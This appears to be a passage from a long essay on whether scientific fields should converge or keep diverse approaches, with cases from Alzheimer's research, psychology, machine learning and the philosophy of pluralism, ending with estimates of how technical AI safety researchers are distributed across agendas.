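The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain clumps of a protein called amyloid-beta. According to the amyloid cascade hypothesis, which became influential in the early 1990s, this protein starts a chain of events that eventually kills brain cells. The hypothesis had strong genetic support, because some families with mutations that affect amyloid develop the disease in middle age. Yet Quanta Magazine (2022) reports that companies and funders spent billions of dollars on trials of dozens of drugs aimed at amyloid, and almost none of the trials showed a meaningful benefit.

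Critics say that amyloid also crowded out other research. APM Reports (2019) found that grants went overwhelmingly to amyloid research in the 1990s and early 2000s, which effectively stifled alternative theories. Scientific American's *It's Time to Shift Tactics on Alzheimer's Disease* describes researchers on other approaches who struggled to win grants and publish. It also quotes the journalist Sharon Begley, who investigated the complaints and called the amyloid camp "neither organized nor nefarious". Some scientists persisted, including Ruth Itzhaki of the University of Manchester, who studied whether a herpes virus contributes to the disease.

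The Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, disputes the claim that funders shut out other hypotheses. Its *Contrary to Clear, Verifiable Facts, Secretary Kennedy Continues to Repeat Harmful Myths* reports that less than 14% of new Alzheimer's projects at the National Institutes of Health between 2014 and 2023 focused on amyloid as the target for treatment. Most of the critics' complaints concern earlier years, so this figure does not contradict them. It also counts projects rather than money and excludes company-funded trials. Dennis Selkoe, a leading amyloid researcher, has agreed that broader research would have put the field further ahead, but he blamed small overall budgets rather than a campaign against rivals. Even without such a campaign, the alternatives get nothing if a small budget can support only a few projects and every reviewer ranks amyloid first.

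Trials of antibodies that remove amyloid have tested the hypothesis more directly. In April 2026, Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* combined 17 trials with 20,342 people with mild symptoms. After 18 months, the antibodies made little or no difference to memory and thinking. The average benefit was 0.11 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen patient on an antibody would do better than one on placebo about 53% of the time. Brain swelling affected 119 in 1,000 people on the antibodies and 12 in 1,000 on placebo.

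Many Alzheimer's researchers objected that the Cochrane review had combined failed drugs with successful ones. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reports that only two of the 17 trials tested the antibodies now in use, lecanemab and donanemab. The objection is fair if the question is whether to prescribe those two drugs. The failed trials are still evidence on whether removing amyloid helps in general, but only where the drug did remove it, and several of the drugs had little effect on amyloid. The psychiatrist Robert Howard noted that even in individual trials, the benefits were generally about 2% of the range of the test scores.

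Later results in 2026 did not settle the matter. Lecanemab's makers reported that after five years, patients on the drug scored 2.05 points better on an 18-point dementia scale than people in outside studies. EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* (2026) notes that the randomised comparison with placebo ended at 18 months, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. In October, another antibody, sabirnetug, lowered amyloid but missed its main goal of slowing cognitive decline, according to Walters's *Sabirnetug Misses Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Alzheimer Disease Trial* (2026).

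A drug aimed at tau, the other main protein linked to the disease, has looked more promising. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that patients at one dose level of diranersen declined 38% less over 96 weeks than those first assigned to placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same scale. The trial was mid-stage, and *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs* (Bell, 2026) notes that higher doses unexpectedly did no better. Success against tau would not refute the amyloid hypothesis, since its supporters think amyloid sets off the changes in tau.

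Together, the antibody trials are strong evidence that removing amyloid after symptoms begin does not stop the disease, but weaker evidence about what starts it, because later damage may continue without amyloid. A fairer test is to remove amyloid earlier. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma* (2026) describes a current trial that does this, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3. Such trials depend on scans and blood tests that did not exist when the hypothesis became popular. Some early trials enrolled patients who had no amyloid plaques.

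Researchers have broadened their search without waiting for the answer. Developments Today's *Alzheimer's Drug Pipeline Expands Beyond Amyloid as Trials Surge* reports that amyloid drugs now make up about 20% of Alzheimer's drugs in trials, down from roughly a third in 2016. The total grew by 40% over the same period, so the number of amyloid drugs fell only slightly while the number of others rose by about two thirds. Companies and funders diversified mostly by adding projects. The years of concentration on amyloid look excessive in hindsight, but until another approach clearly works, nobody can say how much sooner a broader search would have given patients a better treatment.

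### What historical cases can prove

Ulcers, continental drift and neural networks became standard examples because the minority turned out to be right. Suppose scientists abandon 1,000 approaches, and 20 of them would have worked. If historians write about 15 of those 20 and 15 of the other 980, the dissenters will have been right in half of the recorded cases, even though only 2% of the abandoned approaches would have worked.

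People who argue for dissent cite cold fusion less often than other cases. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result, and most physicists lost interest within months, but a small group kept working on it for decades. From 2015 Google spent around $10 million on a new search by about 30 researchers, who reported in 2019 that they had found no evidence of fusion. Their work improved some measuring techniques, but the long search for cold fusion itself has so far taken time and money without success. Dissenters can also be defending an old consensus, as Jeffreys was when he went on rejecting continental drift long after most geologists had accepted it.

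The ulcer case shows that a field can neglect a correct hypothesis even when the means to test it are available, and the history of continental drift shows that a small minority's work can help a field change its mind later. Neither case can show how often this happens, or whether a field with more dissenters would have done better overall.

To find that out, historians would have to choose their cases without knowing how they ended. They could, for example, list every approach in several fields that lost nine tenths of its researchers between 1900 and 1950. They would use only documents from the time to judge how strong the evidence against each approach was and which tools researchers lacked. They would then record whether anyone revived it, whether that person was a long-standing dissenter or a newcomer like Warren, and how much the continued work had cost. Many approaches would have no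 known outcome because nobody tried them again, so scientists would have to test a random selection of these.

Such a sample would help funders decide how much dissent to fund. Suppose one abandoned approach in fifty eventually succeeds, and funding each one costs $1 million a year for 20 years. Each success then costs $1 billion. That is a good price for getting an effective Alzheimer's drug 20 years sooner, but a poor one if a new instrument would have led other researchers to the same discovery at about the same time.

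## The case for convergence

The histories of ulcer research and neural networks show what a field can lose by agreeing too early. A field also loses something by staying divided, but historians can't easily point to a discovery that it failed to make as a result. Researchers who share a framework can build on one another's results, use the same tools and compare their findings, and newcomers have less to learn before they can contribute. Even a mediocre framework can bring these gains if everybody uses it. As the models have already shown, some methods also need a critical mass of people, and communities that share fewer results take longer to find the better option.

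### How results accumulate

*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) makes the best-known argument for settling on a shared theory. Kuhn wrote that in the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views about electricity as there were important experimenters. Each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and decide which effects a theory should explain. After most of them accepted Benjamin Franklin's theory, they could do what Kuhn called normal science, studying a few effects in detail and designing special equipment for this. They no longer needed to write books defending their basic concepts, because the colleagues who read their papers already accepted those concepts.

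Franklin thought electricity was a single fluid, which physicists no longer believe. Kuhn's argument allows for such errors. He quoted Francis Bacon's remark that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion", because the failures of a precise theory are easier to notice when everyone uses it. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's theory allowed. Astronomers could recognise such a small discrepancy only because generations of them had calculated orbits from the same laws. Einstein's general relativity explained it in 1915.

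But researchers doing normal science find errors only in what they measure. Doctors who blamed stomach acid for ulcers had a shared framework and increasingly effective drugs, yet they overlooked the bacterium that causes many ulcers.

Sharing tools spreads their fixed costs. Hooker (2020) reports in *The Hardware Lottery* that a new computer chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. A chip that costs $50 million to develop works out to $5,000 per researcher if 10,000 use it, but $1 million each if only 50 do.

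Shared software has a similar effect. For much of the period before the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn Lisp or Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to build. Better software for neural networks appeared in the 2000s, so newcomers could start from other people's code. This presumably shortened their training, though direct measurements of the time saved are hard to find. The shared tools also made other approaches harder to pursue by comparison, because anyone who chose one had to work without them.

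### A model of fragmented fields

Fields with many rival schools often seem to progress slowly, but slow progress could be the cause of the division instead of the result. Balietti, Mäs and Helbing (2015), in *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress*, used a simulation to separate the two. They placed 100 scientists at random in a square with the true answer at its centre. A scientist's position is their current answer, and their "approach" is the direction and speed in which that answer is moving. At each step, the position changes by

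(truth − position)/τ + approach + noise

The first term represents the pull of the evidence, which is weaker when τ is larger. Scientists also adjust their approach towards the average approach of colleagues whose answers are within R of their own.

Ignoring noise, a scientist stops where the evidence exactly cancels the approach, and the distance from the truth is τ times the approach's speed. Averaging helps because approaches that point in different directions partly cancel, so the average approach is slower. Suppose τ is 1 and approaches have random directions and a typical speed of 0.4. A scientist alone would stop about 0.4 units from the truth. A school of ten that averaged its members' approaches would stop about 0.13 away, and a united field of 100 about 0.04 away. If the evidence were ten times weaker, even the united field would stop about 0.4 away.

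In the simulations, scientists with a radius of 0.15 or more almost always agreed on an answer close to the truth within 2,000 steps. Those with smaller radii tended to form separate clusters further from the truth. Balietti and colleagues then started the scientists in anything from one to 15 groups, all equally far from the truth, and measured how long three quarters of them took to get within 0.05 of it. Fields with more groups took longer, especially when the radius was small. Starting closer to the truth hardly affected how divided a field was later. In this model, fragmentation therefore slows progress rather than the reverse. Weak evidence also makes a field slower and more divided, which would explain part of the pattern in real disciplines.

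The timing rule favours united fields, because a field where one school of 20 had found the answer would still count as unsuccessful. The model also has no false peaks, and its scientists err in random directions, so averaging removes most of the error. Averaging would not remove a shared error, such as those Danchev and colleagues suspected in centralised groups of biologists. The simulated scientists did better when they sometimes deviated from their group, and Balietti and colleagues recommended both more contact between schools and more tolerance of such deviations. Their results support talking to rival schools more clearly than closing them down.

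### Psychology's thousands of measures

Psychologists use questionnaires and tests to measure constructs, which are qualities such as self-esteem or job satisfaction that nobody can observe directly. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) reports that a database kept by the American Psychological Association contains more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers had used most measures only once or twice. Fifteen tests were called "job satisfaction scale", and 19 were called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire". *A Fragmented Field* (Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues, 2025) examined records from the past 30 years and found thousands of new constructs and measures each year, with a trend towards greater fragmentation.

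Two studies of job satisfaction may disagree by chance, because they studied different people, or because they used different questionnaires. When every study uses its own questionnaire, later researchers can't easily tell which explanation is right. Elson and colleagues add that psychologists often alter established questionnaires, for example by dropping questions, and don't always report it. So even studies that appear to use the same questionnaire may not have comparable results.

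Measurement error helps duplicate constructs to survive. The correlation that researchers observe between two questionnaires is

true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If two questionnaires measure exactly the same thing and each has a reliability of 0.7, their scores will correlate at only 0.7. Researchers could easily take this as evidence of two related but distinct constructs. They also have a reason to want that result, because a paper that introduces a construct may attract hundreds or thousands of citations. In *Read My Lips*, Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2025) report that the number of constructs in the psychology of work has more than doubled since 2013, and they call for a moratorium on new ones.

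Personality research shows what psychologists can gain by consolidating their concepts. Researchers once studied "will to achieve", "dependability", "prudence" and "self-control" under separate names. Psychologists later grouped these as conscientiousness, one of five broad traits, as Bowling and colleagues recount. In 1991 Murray Barrick and Michael Mount combined earlier studies under the five headings and found that conscientious people tended to perform better in every type of job they examined. Without the common headings, they would have had small, separate sets of studies about different traits.

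Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024), in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, reply that variety is useful because rival theories of psychopathy need different measures, and because a finding that holds up under several measures is more trustworthy than one that depends on a single questionnaire. Suppose that 20 studies of 100 people each estimate a correlation, and that flaws in a typical questionnaire shift the result by 0.15. If all 20 use the same questionnaire, their average will be precise to about 0.02 but wrong by roughly 0.15, and repeating the studies won't reveal the error. If they use 20 questionnaires whose flaws are independent, the average will typically be within about 0.04 of the right answer.

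That works only if the questionnaires all measure the same construct, and tests with the same name may measure different ones. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, gives the example of "organizational culture", which researchers have applied to values, practices and symbols, among other things. Merging measures by name could hide such differences. A field probably does best with a handful of measures for each construct, each used often enough that researchers can learn its faults. Psychology has far more than that. The counts can't show how much faster psychology would have progressed with fewer measures, but they show that researchers may fail to converge even when most of them would benefit.

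### Machine learning and its benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers agreed early about how to compare their methods. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, created a public collection of datasets. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA, the American military's research agency, with making shared tests, or benchmarks, the norm in AI. Such a benchmark has four parts: a definition of what to predict, a dataset split into training and test examples, a scoring method, and a public ranking.

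The most influential benchmark was ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. AlexNet's five guesses left out the right label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. In 2017, the contest's last year, the winner's error rate was 2.3%.

In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning once carried a lot of stigma. He thinks striking results on a test that everyone understood changed people's minds, and that without such tests the change might have come many years later. Agreement on how to judge results thus helped a minority approach overturn the majority's view.

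The field then moved quickly. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 scientists who were active at leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. A deep learning conference founded in 2013 became one of the three most influential within a few years, and the older conferences shifted towards the same work. Scientists who were already successful or belonged to established teams adapted more slowly. Those who stayed close to their earlier research published more papers, but after 2012 their papers had less impact. This held after Bao and colleagues controlled for the popularity of the new topics.

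Convergence helped machine learning partly because researchers used one family of methods for many purposes, so an advance in one area could help in others. Residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network, helped to win the ImageNet contest in 2015. Two years later they were part of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Language researchers could not have borrowed so directly from image researchers if the two groups had used unrelated methods. But machine learning converged after one approach had clearly won, so its success is weak evidence for converging before such a result.

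### Ideas that don't suit the hardware

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available computers and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades because ordinary processors are poor at the large matrix multiplications they need. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, do them well. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

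Chip designers now build for neural networks, so unusual ideas may face the disadvantage neural networks once had. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design meant to better recognise objects seen from different angles. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on specialised chips. Comparing it with a standard network on those chips partly tests how well each design suits the hardware.

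Benchmarks can disadvantage ideas in a similar way. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Bernard Koch and David Peterson's argument that improving a proven method is the safest choice when prestigious publication depends on record accuracy. They think this partly explains why several other methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded so quickly from about 2014. The records may mean little, since *Position* (2026) cites evidence that changing the test set or random starting point can affect accuracy by more than the reported gain.

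*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that the diversity of topics in AI preprints had stagnated, and that research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research. Like the citation counts, these figures don't show whether researchers neglected anything better, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. In 2020 she doubted that ever larger networks were a sustainable path, but they have continued to bring major advances, so concentrating on them has paid off so far.

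Researchers can also influence which ideas the hardware suits. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before they are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to produce the chips. A company that can pay for chips can do this more easily than a small group with an unusual idea.

### Agreeing on tests, problems and solutions

A field can converge on how to evaluate results, on which problems to solve, or on how to solve them. Psychologists who use 15 different job satisfaction scales have not converged on how to evaluate results. Contestants in the 2012 ImageNet competition agreed on a problem and a test but not on a solution, and within a few years most of them agreed on a solution too.

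Researchers who share a test also share a problem to some extent, because the test has to specify what counts as success. But they can still pursue different solutions. For example, Elson and colleagues list four depression scales with more than 10,000 uses each, yet doctors still treat depression with several kinds of drugs and psychotherapy. Similarly, *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that logistic regression, an older statistical method, remains strongly established in medicine despite the spread of deep learning. Medical researchers often want to know how much each factor contributes to a disease, which a more accurate prediction doesn't necessarily show.

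Researchers can therefore get most of the gains from accumulating and comparing results without a common solution. The savings on chips, software and training depend at least partly on one, because researchers have to use similar methods to share them.

A common test does make a field more likely to settle on one solution. A public ranking shows researchers which method is ahead, and if they all copy it, they may abandon one that would have improved more, as in Wu's simulations. Several solutions are more likely to survive when their scores are close or when users want different things. A field can also protect them by funding some methods that are behind but improving, and by comparing methods at equal cost on hardware that suits each.

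The greater danger is a test that measures the wrong thing, since it can lead everyone to the same bad solution. Alignment researchers face this danger if they judge techniques only by how well they work on present AI models. Using several tests with different weaknesses would reduce the danger, just as using several questionnaires does in psychology. It would also partly address the complaint that alignment researchers don't build on one another's work, without requiring them to choose one agenda. And if a test proves misleading, a field can replace it much faster than it can rebuild an approach that everyone has abandoned.

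## Should diversity be temporary or permanent?

After a field has compared its rival approaches, it has to decide whether to keep the ones that did worse. If it pursued several only to find the best one, it can now drop the rest. Supporters of permanent pluralism think it should keep several indefinitely, even when one is clearly ahead.

Zollman wanted diversity to be temporary. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he warned against diversity that lasts so long "as to hinder the convergence to one action". Kitcher similarly described the community's goal as "universal acceptance of the true theory", along with solving that theory's remaining problems and putting it to use.

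Lasting disagreement can do harm. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) points out that while doctors disagree, some patients get the worse treatment. Companies can also exploit a divided field, as when tobacco interests funded asbestos research to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. An industry can mislead a field without changing any scientist's mind by funding only those whose methods tend to favour it.

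These harms come mainly from disagreement about what to do, and a field can agree on a course of action while a few laboratories keep studying an alternative. Medicine has less room to do this, because research ethics allows doctors to enrol patients in a trial only if they are uncertain which treatment is better, so a strong consensus can rule out further trials.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) describes the philosopher Sandra Mitchell's distinction between competitive and compatible pluralism, which helps to sort the arguments for permanent diversity. In competitive pluralism, rival theories answer the same question, and a field keeps them only until it finds the right one. In compatible pluralism, theories describe different parts or levels of a complex system, so the success of one is no reason to drop the others.

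### Rivals as a source of criticism

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who never hear a true opinion contested will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who drew on Mill, added that scientists may be unable to recognise some evidence against a theory until they have a rival. According to *Feyerabend's well-ordered science* (Shaw, 2018), his favourite example was Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a liquid.

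The botanist Robert Brown described this motion in 1827. It seemed to conflict with classical thermodynamics, which did not allow a particle to keep drawing motion from the heat of a liquid at the same temperature. But physicists didn't know what to measure. Some tried to find the particles' speed, which has no stable value because the paths are jagged. In 1905 Albert Einstein assumed that molecules were striking the particles, and calculated that a particle's typical distance from its starting point should grow with the square root of time. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre wide should move about one micrometre in a given direction in one second, and about two in four seconds. Jean Perrin's experiments soon confirmed the formula.

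The two theories conflicted on whether the laws of thermodynamics hold without exception, and the experiments settled the question. The example therefore supports keeping a rival until someone can test it. Feyerabend would reply that the winning theory has hidden faults of its own, which scientists can find only by using another rival. This is a good argument for always having rivals, but not for keeping any particular one.

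Feyerabend also defended a principle of tenacity, which allows scientists to keep working on a theory indefinitely despite serious difficulties. Theories can improve, and apparent counter-evidence may come from faulty instruments or interpretations. Lakatos suggested that brilliant scholars with enough money might push "any fantastic programme" ahead. If he was right, a programme's later success would be weak evidence that it had deserved support.

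Mill was less committed to permanent disagreement than this use of his work suggests. He expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, and thought this both inevitable and indispensable. To make up for the loss of real opponents, he wanted teachers to find other ways of making students defend their beliefs. A field can get much of the benefit Mill described by teaching the case against its main theory, without paying anyone to develop a rival theory.

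Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that evidence supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and that people who share an assumption rarely notice it. Anthropologists who believed that men's hunting had driven human evolution took ancient chipped stones for hunting tools. Others, who emphasised women's gathering, thought people had used the same stones to collect and prepare plants. Longino concluded that a scientific community needs critics with different standpoints, public venues for their criticism, and members who respond to it.

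This need remains after a field has settled a question, because the new consensus will also rest on assumptions. But the critics Longino has in mind could all work on the same approach, so outside reviewers might meet the need without any rival research programmes. They may find it hard to identify an assumption, though, if nobody has worked out an alternative to it.

### Partial accounts of complex systems

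In their edited collection *Scientific Pluralism* (2006), Stephen Kellert, Longino and Kenneth Waters questioned whether science should aim at a single complete account of the world. Pluralists often compare theories to maps, which leave out different things depending on their purpose. Nuclear physicists, for example, treat the nucleus as a drop of liquid when they estimate the energy released by fission. They treat protons and neutrons as moving almost independently when they explain why certain numbers of either make a nucleus unusually stable. The assumptions conflict, but each model answers questions that the other handles badly.

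In *Why integrative pluralism?*, Mitchell applies a similar idea to the division of labour among social insects. One model might trace it to genetic differences between workers, and another to learning. Each describes what one cause would do on its own, so the models don't contradict each other. Which models apply depends on the species. Ant colonies usually have much less genetic diversity than bee colonies, so a model based on genetic differences may work for honeybees but fail for most ants.

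Mitchell nevertheless thinks there is only one correct account of how the causes combine in honeybees, and the proposed accounts compete with each other. Her position therefore supports keeping a variety of models permanently while expecting scientists to agree about each case. She rejects both the demand for a single theory and the idea that a field should keep every theory its members produce.

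She also denies that scientists with different questions can ignore one another. Biologists often separate four questions about a behaviour, though the answers interact: how it evolved, what use it is now, how it develops in an individual, and what mechanisms produce it. For example, a population's genes limit the variation on which natural selection can act, and selection changes the genes. A project to model the fish of Lake Erie had to combine the effects of invading mussels, falling phosphorus, toxic pollution and fishing. Compatible approaches may therefore need more communication than competing ones, because someone has to fit the results together.

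Longino later argued that some accounts will never fit together. In research on aggression, for instance, behavioural geneticists estimate how much of the variation between people is genetic, while other researchers study the effects of particular environments. Each group measures causes that the other leaves out or holds constant, so nobody can add up their results. Longino thinks this conflict lasts because the world is complex, whereas other pluralists think it lasts because scientists continue to have different interests.

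Both explanations predict that no future theory will unite the approaches, but this is hard to know in advance. Astrophysicists, for example, have modelled separate features of a radio source and then combined these models into one overall model. The philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy recommends making claims about a particular field at a particular time. It is much easier to show that a field needs several models now than that it always will.

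### Old systems that keep producing results

Hasok Chang's *Is Water H2O?* (2012) argues for actively maintaining several systems of scientific practice in the same field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the benefits he expects into those of toleration, where different systems each produce something valuable, and those of interaction, where they produce something valuable together. One of Chang's examples of interaction is satellite navigation, which uses Newtonian mechanics for the satellites' orbits, quantum physics for their clocks, and relativity to correct the clocks.

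Newton's and Einstein's theories predict different orbits for Mercury, and Einstein's prediction fits the observations better. Engineers still use Newton's theory because it is simpler and accurate enough for most purposes. A theory can therefore be less accurate on one question and still be the best tool for others.

More controversially, Chang claims that chemists gave up phlogiston too soon. He argues that the concept captured something like chemical energy, which Lavoisier's followers neglected because they concentrated on weights. Phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's theory competed to explain combustion, but on Chang's account they also answered partly different questions. It is much harder to show that keeping phlogiston would have helped, since nineteenth-century scientists developed the concept of energy without it.

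*Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* models a community whose members judge approaches by different standards. The scientists did best when they constantly told one another about every approach they discovered, including those they considered worthless, because someone else might find one invaluable. The model measures success by how well each scientist's approach meets that scientist's own standards, so the community has no need to converge. If real fields work this way, publishing detailed records of discarded approaches could be a low-effort alternative to maintaining them all.

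### Feyerabend's pluralism with Peirce's economics

Feyerabend wanted scientists both to invent new theories and to persist with old ones, but he never explained how to divide resources between the two. Drawing on Peirce's economics of research, Shaw argues that a field should gradually reduce work on an approach as its returns diminish, instead of ending it. This leaves money for new ideas while giving old ones a chance to recover. Shaw's example of successful persistence is Ludwig Boltzmann, who defended atomism in the late nineteenth century, when it looked like a failing programme.

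Shaw also criticises the models of Kitcher, Strevens, and Weisberg and Muldoon for assuming that someone can predict what research will find. In 1910 a funder would have classed work on blackbody radiation as quantum physics, and could not have known that it would later matter to climate science. An approach that looks poor over the next ten years may prove better over fifty. Experts' estimates are also suspect because they depend on methods and background theories that a rival approach might overturn. In an analysis of 32,546 grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, novelty contributed 1.4 points to a proposal's score, while another criterion contributed 6.7.

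Strevens conceded that the best allocation may be impossible to find without knowing each programme's potential. But this ignorance weakens the case for any exact division of labour more than the case for dividing it at all. In the earlier example with 20 researchers and ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, suppose nobody knows which method has the higher ceiling. Putting ten people on each gives a 56.9% chance of success, close to the 58.8% that a fully informed planner could achieve. Putting everyone on a method chosen at random gives 38.9% on average.

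Shaw's proposal still requires some prediction. He accepts that experts can forecast progress within an established programme, and that urgent problems may justify relying on estimates of which approach will work soonest. For new projects, he suggests a lottery like the one Wu and O'Connor discuss, but with equal chances for everything except crank proposals. Established programmes would need separate, longer grants, because if a fifth of proposals won each lottery, a project that needed three grants in a row would have less than a 1% chance of getting them.

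Shaw warns that the evidence for diminishing returns is too messy to support firm policy. Better technology can make research cheaper, and some revolutions, such as the quantum revolution, arrive suddenly. A funder who slows a programme on schedule might do so just before a new instrument makes it productive again.

### Supporting a small minority

A compromise between the two views is for most researchers to converge while a funded minority continues with something else. Kitcher's remarks on phlogiston fit this. By the 1790s only a handful of chemists, including Joseph Priestley, were still trying to revive the theory. Kitcher agreed with Kuhn that Priestley had probably persisted longer than was reasonable, but thought it "no bad thing" for the community that someone gave the theory every last chance.

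A minority can be useful even if it is small and its approach is unlikely to succeed. Suppose 100 researchers choose between two approaches, at most one of which can succeed. The chance of success has a ceiling of 90% for one approach and 5% for the other, and each researcher adds as much as in the example with 20 researchers. If everyone joins the favourite, the chance of success is 90.0%. Moving ten researchers to the other approach raises it to 93.1%, and moving 20 raises it to 94.3%. The best split puts 36 in the minority and gives 94.7%, so the first ten provide about two thirds of the possible gain.

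If an approach needs a critical mass, a minority can be too small to achieve much. Under Kitcher's S-shaped return function, if an approach needs 30 people to reach its full return, ten people achieve 26% of that return and five achieve 7%. A funder with ten positions would therefore do better to put them all into one such approach than to split them between two equally promising ones.

The minority is there to keep testing an alternative, which it can do without disagreeing with everyone else. *The mix matters* reports that scientists who work only on their favourite hypothesis do better as a group if they hold to their views when colleagues disagree, but that moving towards their colleagues' views does no harm if they also explore other hypotheses. A field that funds exploration can therefore probably let its members' opinions converge.

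Some strategies decision theorists recommend for bandit problems also reduce exploration over time. Someone with a 5% chance of trying a less promising option in each round will try one about 50 times in 1,000 rounds. If the chance is instead one divided by the round number, they will try one only seven or eight times, about half of them in the first two dozen rounds. This resembles Shaw's advice to slow down without stopping. But a research group can't shrink indefinitely, because people who work on something once a decade will lose the skill. At some point the field has to choose between keeping a working group and keeping only its records.

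### When to stop

In Kitcher's model, scientists can end a dispute once one theory has overcome its problems and the other, after a fair trial, has not. The trial is fair if enough people work on the theory, but real scientists rarely know how many that is. Feyerabend doubted that any signal for ending a dispute could be reliable, because a theory might decline for 50 or 100 years before a long period of progress. His objection is strongest against a fixed deadline, and it doesn't show that scientists can never have enough evidence to move most of their effort to another theory.

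Agreement is a poor signal that diversity can end, because Zollman's communities often agree before they have tested the better option properly. A stopping rule can depend on evidence instead. Suppose scientists in his original case start with even odds that the new treatment is better, and keep testing it until the odds reach 99 to 1 either way. They will be wrong about 1% of the time. By a standard statistical calculation, reaching those odds takes an average of about 560,000 trials if the new treatment succeeds 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, but only about 220 if it succeeds 55% or 45% of the time. A deadline long enough for the easy problem would be far too short for the hard one. The rule also requires scientists to keep testing a treatment they have begun to doubt.

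Most scientific disputes have no such running score, so someone has to interpret the evidence. The researchers who understand an approach best usually have careers invested in it or in a rival. Wu and O'Connor suggest that a funder could collect results that individual laboratories miss, but a funder relies on the same experts to assess them.

Rivals can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on which results would count against their theories. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness did so before experiments with 256 people, published in 2025. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side abandoned its theory. Such a test can narrow a dispute without ending it, and it requires rivals to agree on what they are trying to explain. Alignment researchers with conflicting ideas of what "aligned" means may not agree on that.

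## How alignment effort is distributed and who decides

In 2025 dedicated organisations employed about 600 people full-time on technical AI safety, roughly twice as many as in 2022. The term covers alignment and related work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. If growth continued at about 20% a year, the total passed 700 in 2026. Nobody can give an exact figure, because these counts miss many university researchers, and company engineers who spend only part of their time on safety are hard to classify.

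### Which agendas have the most people

The most detailed breakdown is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers about 70 agendas in the year to November 2025. It estimates the number of full-time staff for most of them. The table gives totals of these estimates for some broad areas.

| Area | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Adjusting models by training them on feedback and similar methods | More than 500 |
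| Interpretability (14 agendas) | 380–930 |
| Systems with formal guarantees | 10–100 |
| Theory, including corrigibility (8 agendas) | 14–73 |

The totals for interpretability and theory count some people more than once, because Arb Research lists them under several agendas. The theory total also leaves out agent foundations, which has no estimate. The first row alone includes nearly as many people as the 600 at dedicated organisations, so the two counts must define safety work differently. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. Its entry on AE Studio, a software company with its own alignment team, listed three papers under nonexistent titles until the company supplied the real ones.

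Conference papers show a similar pattern. Based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts, the three main machine-learning conferences accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety between 2019 and 2026. About 28% concerned interpretability, 25% attacks on models or resistance to such attacks, and 20% alignment training. Scalable oversight accounted for 7% and agent foundations for about 1%, which was also roughly the latter's share of staff at dedicated organisations in 2025. Theorists often publish on internet forums instead of at conferences, so their share of the research is probably somewhat larger than their share of these papers.

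Many researchers are dissatisfied with this distribution. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally doubt that the field is on track, or that its agendas cover the plausible approaches well. They also accurately predicted which agendas their colleagues considered promising, so ignorance of one another's opinions doesn't explain the gaps. Researchers may agree that a neglected agenda needs more people and still find it better for their own careers to work on something else. But AE Studio runs a programme on neglected approaches, so it has an interest in this finding.

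Surveys can also overstate how much independent agreement there is. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled people at an event about which risks deserved more work. One critic objected that the organisers' reading list included widely read memos by high-status people promoting concern about one of these risks, takeovers by humans using AI. An organiser replied that some people had read the memos before answering, but doubted that the memos had influenced them strongly. If the influence was strong, the poll partly measured how persuasive a few memo writers were.

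### Companies with the strongest models

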